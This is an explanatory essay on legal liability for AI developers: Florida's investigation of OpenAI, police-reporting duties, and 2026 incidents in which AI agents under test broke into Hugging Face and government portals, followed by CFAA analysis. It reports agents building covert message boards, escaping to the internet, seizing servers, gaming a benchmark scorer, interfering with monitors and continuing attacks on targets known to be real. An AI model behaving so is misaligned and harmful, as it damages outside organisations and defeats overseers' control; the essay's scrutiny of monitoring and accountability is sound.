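Florida is examining whether its law on accomplices applies to a chatbot's developer. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and the man accused of the shooting had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Florida law treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. Prosecutors subpoenaed the company's management charts and its policies on threats and on reporting crimes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but said it bore no responsibility. The investigation was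 still open in September.

Uthmeier's comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would need to show that the people who run the company had a guilty state of mind. Internal documents might show this, which would explain why the subpoenas are so broad. A chat log alone cannot, because it records the product's output, not what any executive wanted.

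In September Uthmeier proposed a law that would make a company liable if an AI product it owned, controlled or distributed took part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. The legislature would not normally consider the proposal before March. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reports that Uthmeier conceded that you "can't lock up a company behind bars" and said his office was looking at the role of executives.

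Such a law would reach much further than accomplice liability and could punish careful developers as well as careless ones. Later that month, in a separate civil case, Uthmeier asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Within months, the state had gone from investigating how one man used a chatbot to seeking control over the development of new models.

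### Whether to warn the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its automated system flagged it. Human reviewers considered telling the police but decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter to the Canadian government from O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president. The shooter opened a second account, which the company discovered only after police released her name.

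Both sides agree on that much, but they dispute how OpenAI made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on lawsuits in which survivors allege that the safety team found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, and that executives responsible for public relations overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about the executives false and said that public relations played no part. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police.

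OpenAI has since loosened its test for referring accounts to the police, and no longer requires a user to have mentioned all of a target, a method and a time. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account today. This is a strong admission that the earlier threshold was too high, though nobody can know whether a police visit eight months before the attack would have prevented it.

British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to notify police, and the province's attorney general has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents, an order the company is contesting in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

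The law professor Michael Geist warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that a legal duty to report dangerous users, if the threshold were low, would expose innocent people to police investigations and encourage companies to watch their customers more closely. The same reasoning could apply to email and stored documents. A screening system that correctly cleared 99.99% of 500 million harmless users would still flag 50,000 of them. Geist would instead make companies publish their standards and the number of reports they make, with uniform rules if those standards prove too strict. In Tumbler Ridge, however, reviewers had already singled out the right account, so the number of flagged accounts was not the problem. A narrow duty to report cases that trained staff judge to be credible threats would intrude much less on privacy, although it would still depend on the company's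 judgment.

Canada's government introduced a bill in June that relies mostly on disclosure. Chatbots would have to break off any conversation in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would have to describe any procedure they have for notifying police and disclose how often they use it, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Officials told Reuters that the bill could take a year to pass and the new regulator another 18 months to set up, Cheng reported, which would put the regulator in place in late 2028. Until then, companies will largely decide for themselves whether to call the police.

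### The argument for regulating use

Many defenders of the present approach would regulate how people use AI but not how it is developed. A developer usually does not know that a user is planning a crime, and punishing offenders does not restrict harmless uses. The abilities that help criminals also help people defend against them, as when Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign.

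The Justice Department has taken a similar view of software in general. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said in an August 2025 speech about digital assets, quoted by Just Security, that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them.

This argument is persuasive for most crimes, but it is weak on deterrence. Offenders, like developers, weigh a penalty by their chance of suffering it. A fraudster who faces 56 months in prison with a one-in-ten chance of conviction has an expected sentence of 5.6 months, which may be enough to deter someone with a job and a family. For a hacker whom a foreign state protects, the chance is close to zero, so a longer sentence makes no difference. Nor can a sentence deter an attacker who expects to die, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Only someone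 who noticed the danger beforehand could have stopped her.

The threat of prison also fails to deter some people, and how much that matters depends on the harm. Suppose that a model gave 10,000 people the ability to commit a certain crime, that all of them were tempted, and that the threat of prison deterred 99.9% of them. Ten would still go ahead. Ten more frauds would be tolerable for the sake of a useful product, since courts can recover much of the money, but ten attempts to spread a lethal pathogen would not be, because punishment could not undo even one successful attack.

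When deterrence fails, someone has to deny the offender the means to commit the crime. Supporters of regulating use can reply that companies already do this by closing accounts, and that a law could require them to watch for dangerous customers without regulating development. That would work for models that run on the developer's own computers, but not for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can run a copy without a company seeing what they do with it. Just Security points out that Anthropic could discover and stop the espionage campaign only because the hackers chose a proprietary model, and expects attackers to turn to open models as these improve.

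Nobody can recall an open model, so any safeguard has to come before release, and a rule that applies at that point regulates development. Such a rule would also have drawbacks, because open models are cheaper and easier to obtain in poorer countries, and an American rule would not cover Chinese models. Just Security therefore argues that China should ideally strengthen safeguards in parallel, and that the United States should keep working on its own models even if China does not.

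## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and what monitoring caught

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Within a month, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests, and in September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal in June. OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, have published enough dates to show when their monitoring worked and when it didn't.

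Both developers and Britain's AI Security Institute often run such tests without the safeguards that customers get. The cases are therefore better evidence of how closely developers watch their own tests than of how customers' agents behave.

### From a note in May to the break-in in July

On 12 May an agent in an OpenAI training run needed a file it could not reach. On a server that supplied software to the company's test machines, it left a note asking other agents to upload the file. OpenAI had intended most agents to work alone, and many offline, but others found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way through the server to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who would later run the security response did not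 grasp its importance.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that its agents were using the message board. OpenAI's technical report says that the staff on call "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

A week later the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server. Another alert, on 5 July, led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and later rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. The leaders responsible for the response still did not know about the board, although their colleagues had identified it eight days earlier. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

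By the next day agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for help on outside services. On 10 July one found and shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

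Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, and that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from end to end. It did not know whose agents they were. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

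OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a whole cluster of machines. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. OpenAI learned from this that its agents were probably the attackers, nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. It announced this on 21 July.

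Hugging Face had contained the attack and disclosed it publicly three days before the OpenAI alert that led the two companies' teams to make contact. The first public account was accurate on each point but gave a more favourable impression. As PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarised it, OpenAI's security team discovered the anomalous activity, Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and then the two teams made contact.

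### What investigators saw because OpenAI let them in

Hugging Face could study only the traces the attack left on its own machines. It counted more than 17,600 hacking actions and attributed the attack to two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The attack actually involved hundreds of agents.

That figure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which investigated with help from the safety group Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they could read the agents' messages and the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)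 reported.

The agents' apparent motive was also visible only to insiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The effort was pointless because OpenAI was using its own version of the test, which didn't check whether a solver had found the answer by the intended route. Some agents had read the published version, which does check this. So hundreds of agents attacked another company for no gain in score, let alone money or secrets. A prosecutor looking for criminal intent would find little resemblance between that motive and an ordinary hacker's.

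Some agents refused to join in, including one that wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". These refusals are encouraging, but they also mean that a tester who samples only a few runs could see only good behaviour from a model while other copies of it are attacking someone. Some agents have also interfered with the systems that monitor them, so even a complete set of logs may be unreliable.

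OpenAI chose the period that METR investigated, 7 to 13 July, and could redact the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR points out. This statement appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the report's opening. The investigators were unpaid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They couldn't question the model that did most of the hacking because OpenAI had blocked access to it, reportedly even for its own researchers.

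Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong thought these limits were severe. They pointed out that METR had so little time that it relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, even though a version of that model had taken part in the attack. In one case GPT-5.6 did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and METR caught the omission. One reader wanted a law requiring companies to admit investigators after serious incidents, similar to how the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Others noted that OpenAI first offered METR two days, then twice invited the team back to see more data.

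The report showed that the attack was much larger than outsiders had thought, but the dates it covered excluded most of what bears on OpenAI's own conduct, including the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, and the agents' takeover of a research cluster on 19 July. The public has only OpenAI's word for these events. OpenAI volunteered these embarrassing facts, but nobody independent has established why staff let the test continue.

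METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

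### Anthropic and Meta check their own tests

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found six in which a Claude model broke into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the search, notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By publication it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

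The break-ins resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online, and the models found real targets while looking for a fictional one.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In its written reasoning, it had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then dismissed that possibility. An unreleased research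 model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and contrasts them with OpenAI's, in which agents broke out of a closed environment. The distinction is fair for most of what happened, but it is weakest for Opus 4.7, which kept going after the misunderstanding had cleared up. The company concedes that watching the logs in real time, or checking the internet connections before the tests began, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

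On 5 August, Meta became the third developer in about two weeks to report such a break-in. It said in a statement that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner for the model's internet access.

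### The Australian cases

OpenAI was also searching its past runs, and the results were in some ways more troubling. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. This is harder to understand than agents hacking the wrong thing in ExploitGym, a test that tells them to hack something. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

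Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

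The news reached the Prime Minister's office 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least 29 more to write to anyone. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first of these delays, because OpenAI already knew about the incident during the second, which was a choice or at least a lapse.

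Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better. That week it disclosed another case. According to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026), a model had extracted unpublished fire statistics from a New South Wales government service, probably in June, and state officials learned of it on 1 October.

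### Who noticed, and who had to be told

| Break-in | Who noticed first | Time taken | Did the developer's live monitoring raise the alarm? | Who was told, and when | Did an AI law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face: days. OpenAI: nine days to make the link | Partly: earlier alerts concerned OpenAI's own systems | Police, by Hugging Face; Hugging Face, by OpenAI, 20 July; the public, 16 and 21 July | No federal law |
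| Anthropic models at three organisations, from April | Anthropic, looking back | About three months for the earliest | No | Two victims, 27 July (third not yet reached); the public, 30 July | No federal law |
| Meta model at a third-party service | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The public, 5 August | No federal law |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, looking back | Up to 54 days | No | Services Australia, 10 September | No dedicated Australian law |
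| OpenAI model in New South Wales fire data, probably June | OpenAI, looking back | Officials waited about three months or more | No | State officials, 1 October; the public, 2 October | No dedicated Australian law |

The last column covers laws written for AI. Some American states require developers to report certain safety incidents, and other laws may apply when a break-in exposes personal data. Australia's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. But the companies mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. Anthropic took three days to contact its victims after finding all three cases, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to contact Services Australia.

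### Three ways to read the record

Hugging Face's own defences caught the July attack, but in the other cases with public dates, nobody noticed for weeks or months. Critics of the present approach can cite these delays as evidence that monitoring failed. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Even so, the failure seems to have been due more to where monitoring was used than to the technology, and how widely a company monitors its models depends on its money and priorities.

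Defenders of voluntary oversight can argue from the same dates that monitoring worked, though late, and led to correction. OpenAI's alert of 19 July did not depend on Hugging Face's announcement, so the company would probably have found the agents in its own systems anyway. Its disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search, and within a day Anthropic found what had gone unnoticed since April. Meta's announcement came soon afterwards. No regulator ordered any of this, and an inspectorate that demanded the same search would probably have waited more than two days for it. This argument is weakened by the fact that the disclosures began with a victim that could detect an AI attack and was willing to announce it. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything, and Services Australia learned of its break-in from the company whose agent was responsible.

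A third reading is that monitoring worked but nobody with the authority to act on it did so. The events of 27 June fit this reading best, because a tool raised an alert, staff correctly identified the cause, and the test went on. If someone had stopped the test then and kept it stopped until the company understood the message board, the attack two weeks later would probably not have happened. OpenAI did have people with the authority to act on alerts, since it took a compromised server offline on 5 July within hours of one. But the people who understood what the agents were doing could not stop the tests, and the warning did not reach those who could.

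The third reading is closer to the truth outside the company. Federal officials can't intervene in a test they don't know about. The voluntary review would not have covered the model behind most of the attack, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Each reading suggests a different remedy. If monitoring failed, developers need to watch more of their runs, and a duty to report incidents would achieve little by itself because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed. If the problem was slow reporting, as in Australia after 12 August, a reporting deadline would address it. If the 27 June alert was warning enough, someone needed both the duty and the power to stop the run. The evidence supports all three readings to some extent, but the June alert is the hardest for defenders of voluntary oversight to explain away, because better detection would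 not have changed the outcome.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that it "should never have occurred". It also argued that the risks "extend beyond OpenAI" and that many other companies' models, including open ones, would soon have comparable abilities. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support this argument, as do METR's dozens of cases. It is a good reply to the charge that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but a weaker defence of letting each company set its own precautions, because Hugging Face can't choose whose agents attack it.

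By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It later paused a stage of training on its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August, which it said had caused significant cost and delay. It now requires software to read the reasoning of every model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol during training and tests that involve tools. It has also tightened the isolation of test machines and is training models to stop when a task is impossible.

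The change most relevant to what happened in June is that when the most severe kind of alert sounds, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Previously, the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can halt a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules are sensible, but they are internal, and the company could relax them if false alarms became expensive.

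On 6 October OpenAI's Jason Kwon appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon apologised, acknowledged that the company should have alerted the government sooner and promised to report future incidents immediately. Des Viranna, a consultant quoted in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, welcomed the commitments but said they came "only when a parliament asked for them".

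## Whether hacking law reaches a break-in that no person ordered

Hugging Face reported the July break-in to law enforcement, but prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), and apparently none by early December. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September, according to the Associated Press article *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). An investigation may be going on in private, and federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case. A case would be difficult because the CFAA punishes people who break into computers intentionally. Hacking law "assumes a human intended the break-in" (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*), and no person at OpenAI decided to break into Hugging Face.

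### What prosecutors would have to prove

The CFAA (18 U.S.C. 1030) contains several offences. Four of them come close to what happened in July:

| Offence | What the defendant must do | Harm that must follow | Required state of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access | The defendant obtains information | None |
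| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Damage | Intent |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Damage | Recklessness |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Damage and financial loss | None |

A person who breaks in on purpose can therefore be guilty even if the damage was accidental, but none of these offences covers an accidental break-in.

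All four concern a "protected computer", which means any machine used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. In practice, that includes almost every computer connected to the internet, including Hugging Face's servers.

Lack of authorisation also looks easy to prove, although courts have narrowed what counts as unauthorised access. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that using an authorised account for an improper purpose is not by itself a crime, as the legal site Lawfare notes. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, has held that collecting publicly available data is not unauthorised access. Neither ruling would help a defendant much here, because the agents downloaded private code and used credentials that other people had exposed by mistake.

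Those downloads also satisfy the requirement of obtaining information. Damage is less certain. The statute defines it as impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, and copying a file leaves the original intact. Running code on 41 production servers may have impaired them, but prosecutors would need evidence of how. The money Hugging Face spent on its response would count as loss, which is not a substitute for damage. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) argues that the lack of serious damage makes a prosecution less likely.

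Johnson (2026) observes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that a human hacker who had done the same things would almost certainly face charges. With AI agents, prosecutors would also have to establish whose access it was and whether that person or company intended it.

### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent acts

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first appeals court to consider whose access it is when an AI agent uses a website. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the agent was the Assistant, an optional feature of the Comet browser that can find and buy products for a user. Before the launch, Amazon had told Comet's maker, the AI company Perplexity, that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store. Perplexity launched the Assistant anyway, and declined to have it identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the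 CFAA and a similar California statute. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, because Amazon seemed likely to win.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the decision, explains the judges' reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, and they considered the Assistant, "however advanced", a tool. It took screenshots on the user's computer and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. They worried that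 a broader reading could make criminals of ordinary people who shop with an AI browser.

The decision is narrow, because the judges were predicting who would win, not reaching a final verdict. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the answer might change if a company had more control over its agent, or if its own servers contacted the website. ZwillGen, another law firm, adds that the court did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation.

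This ruling does little to help OpenAI. The judges stressed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The July agents worked for days without a user's direction and did not reach Hugging Face through a customer's browser. OpenAI had built them and was their only user, so if an agent is a tool, these were OpenAI's tools. A court could well find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers. But the statute requires intentional access, and the ruling does not help prosecutors prove that the access was intentional.

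Suppose a customer asks an agent for a report on medical spending, and the agent breaks into a government portal through the customer's computer. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the customer might be the one who accessed the portal, although an innocent customer would lack the necessary intent. The developer, which is much better placed to prevent the break-in, would have a good argument that it did not access the portal. Developers thus have a legal reason to route an agent's traffic through customers' machines, even though this doesn't make the agent safer.

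### Who knew what, and when

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the best-known argument for treating the July attack as a crime. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

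He is right about how the reports would read, since the agents sneaked in, shared credentials and left a written record of their reasoning. But the substitution also supplies the one thing prosecutors lack, a human being who intended the break-in. Ohm acknowledged at the same hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

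Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. Bailey and Ohm disagree less than they seem to, because Ohm was describing conduct that should have legal consequences and Bailey was saying what a prosecutor could prove.

The department's own rules for CFAA cases, which Johnson quotes, require prosecutors to be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time of the break-in, the facts that put the computer off limits. The department could change this policy without Congress, but the word "intentionally" would still be in the statute.

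OpenAI says nobody there was aware of those facts. It wanted the agents to hack, but only the software it had given them for the test. By 27 June some staff knew that agents were using an unauthorised message board, but OpenAI did not link the agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after it happened. Staff could know that the agents were misbehaving on OpenAI's own machines without knowing that they were inside another company's. A criminal investigation would be one way to find out whether internal messages contradict this account.

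Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, thinks this defence is getting weaker. He told Johnson that the first company whose agents did this could say it did not know they might, but that after a second, third or fourth case "we can't say that anymore". Tucker reports that by late September Google had joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in disclosing such a break-in.

This argument is weaker for the known cases because of their timing. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins with public dates happened before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, so the earlier ones were not yet known when the later ones took place. The argument applies much better to a break-in in 2027.

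Even then, a company might know that its agents sometimes break in without knowing that a particular break-in is happening. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. If a company ran the same number of tests again with the same fault, and the runs were independent of one another, the chance of at least one more break-in would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,501)^141,006 ≈ 99.8%.

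The company would be practically certain that some run would harm an outsider, although any single run would almost certainly be harmless. Criminal law does not readily treat this statistical certainty as knowledge of a crime, because a firm that puts up enough tall buildings can be almost as sure that a worker will die. But if a company is certain that a fault will cause harm and declines to fix it, that is strong evidence of recklessness. A company that fixed the fault would be much less likely to cause harm and would have a much better defence.

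### Can another doctrine supply the intent?

A US court has already convicted someone whose program caused damage he did not intend. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He meant it to spread quietly, but it multiplied far faster than he expected and crashed computers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction under the CFAA. It held that the government had to prove that he intended to access computers without authorisation, but not that he intended to harm them.

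*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites the case because Morris's program spread without further direction from him. The case shows that a defendant can't escape liability by pointing out that the software was acting alone. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and only the damage was accidental, whereas at OpenAI the break-in itself was apparently an accident. The paper also cites *Bowen v. Porsche*, in which a remote update allegedly damaged a customer's car, but that case is limited in the same way because Porsche meant to send the update. Morris's conviction would be a good precedent against a developer that told an agent to spread through other people's networks and was surprised by the results.

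Another approach is to apply the rule that a corporation can be guilty of a crime an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If 700 employees had attacked Hugging Face to improve the results of an OpenAI project, OpenAI would probably be guilty even if its handbook forbade hacking. Ohm's choice of the word "employee" is important because the rule covers crimes committed by employees.

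The rule attributes a human being's guilty mind to the company, but software has no such mind to attribute. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that AI does not "have intent" in the conventional criminal-law sense, and the Ninth Circuit's description of an agent as a tool supports the same conclusion. Congress could decide to treat agents like employees for this purpose. Courts would then have to decide what a model believed, and its written output may provide evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, wrote that its target was real and carried on. But the change would amount to criminal liability without fault, because the company would be guilty although no person had done anything wrong.

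Some courts have combined what different employees knew to decide what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved telling a jury that a bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. This could matter at OpenAI, where different people understood the message board and ran the security response. But according to the published timeline, even the staff's combined knowledge did not include the access to Hugging Face until 20 July.

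A defendant also cannot avoid guilt through wilful blindness. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that this could apply to an organisation that deploys very capable agents while deliberately not asking how they get their results. OpenAI did not use its monitoring software on the hacking tests, but neglecting to monitor is not enough to meet the test. Prosecutors would need something like a message showing that a manager turned the software off because of what it might reveal. Wilful blindness substitutes only for knowledge, so a court might still ask whether the company intended any access.

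Recklessness fits the facts of July better than any of these. A reckless person knowingly takes a serious risk without good reason. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used the word in a letter to Sam Altman because OpenAI had not acted more drastically once researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and resumed hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. In their favour, they had quickly taken that server offline, and hacking tests serve a legitimate purpose.

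Cohen and colleagues think there is a plausible case for reckless damage when a company disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. Michael Zweiback, a former head of the cybercrime section in the Los Angeles federal prosecutor's office, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told him it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were doing this intentionally.

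Raj has the better reading of the CFAA. In the offence of reckless damage, recklessness relates only to the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who keeps a tiger and doesn't lock the cage. The comparison explains why people want to hold the developers responsible, and also why the CFAA is a poor way to do it. The CFAA is essentially a law against burglary, and an owner whose tiger gets into a neighbour's house has not committed burglary, though they may be guilty of other offences.

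Officials seem disinclined to test the limits of hacking law. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Hawley at a hearing in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Todd Blanche, the Attorney General, has said that the department will investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. TechCrunch, a news site quoted by Techdirt, suggested that prosecutors might be keener if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. That is speculation, but when guilt depends on a novel reading of a statute, the outcome depends largely on whether officials want to try that reading.

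### The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, put forward the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. It is unclear whether they have formally introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, mentioned only plans to do so. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced".

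The bill would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to provide reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

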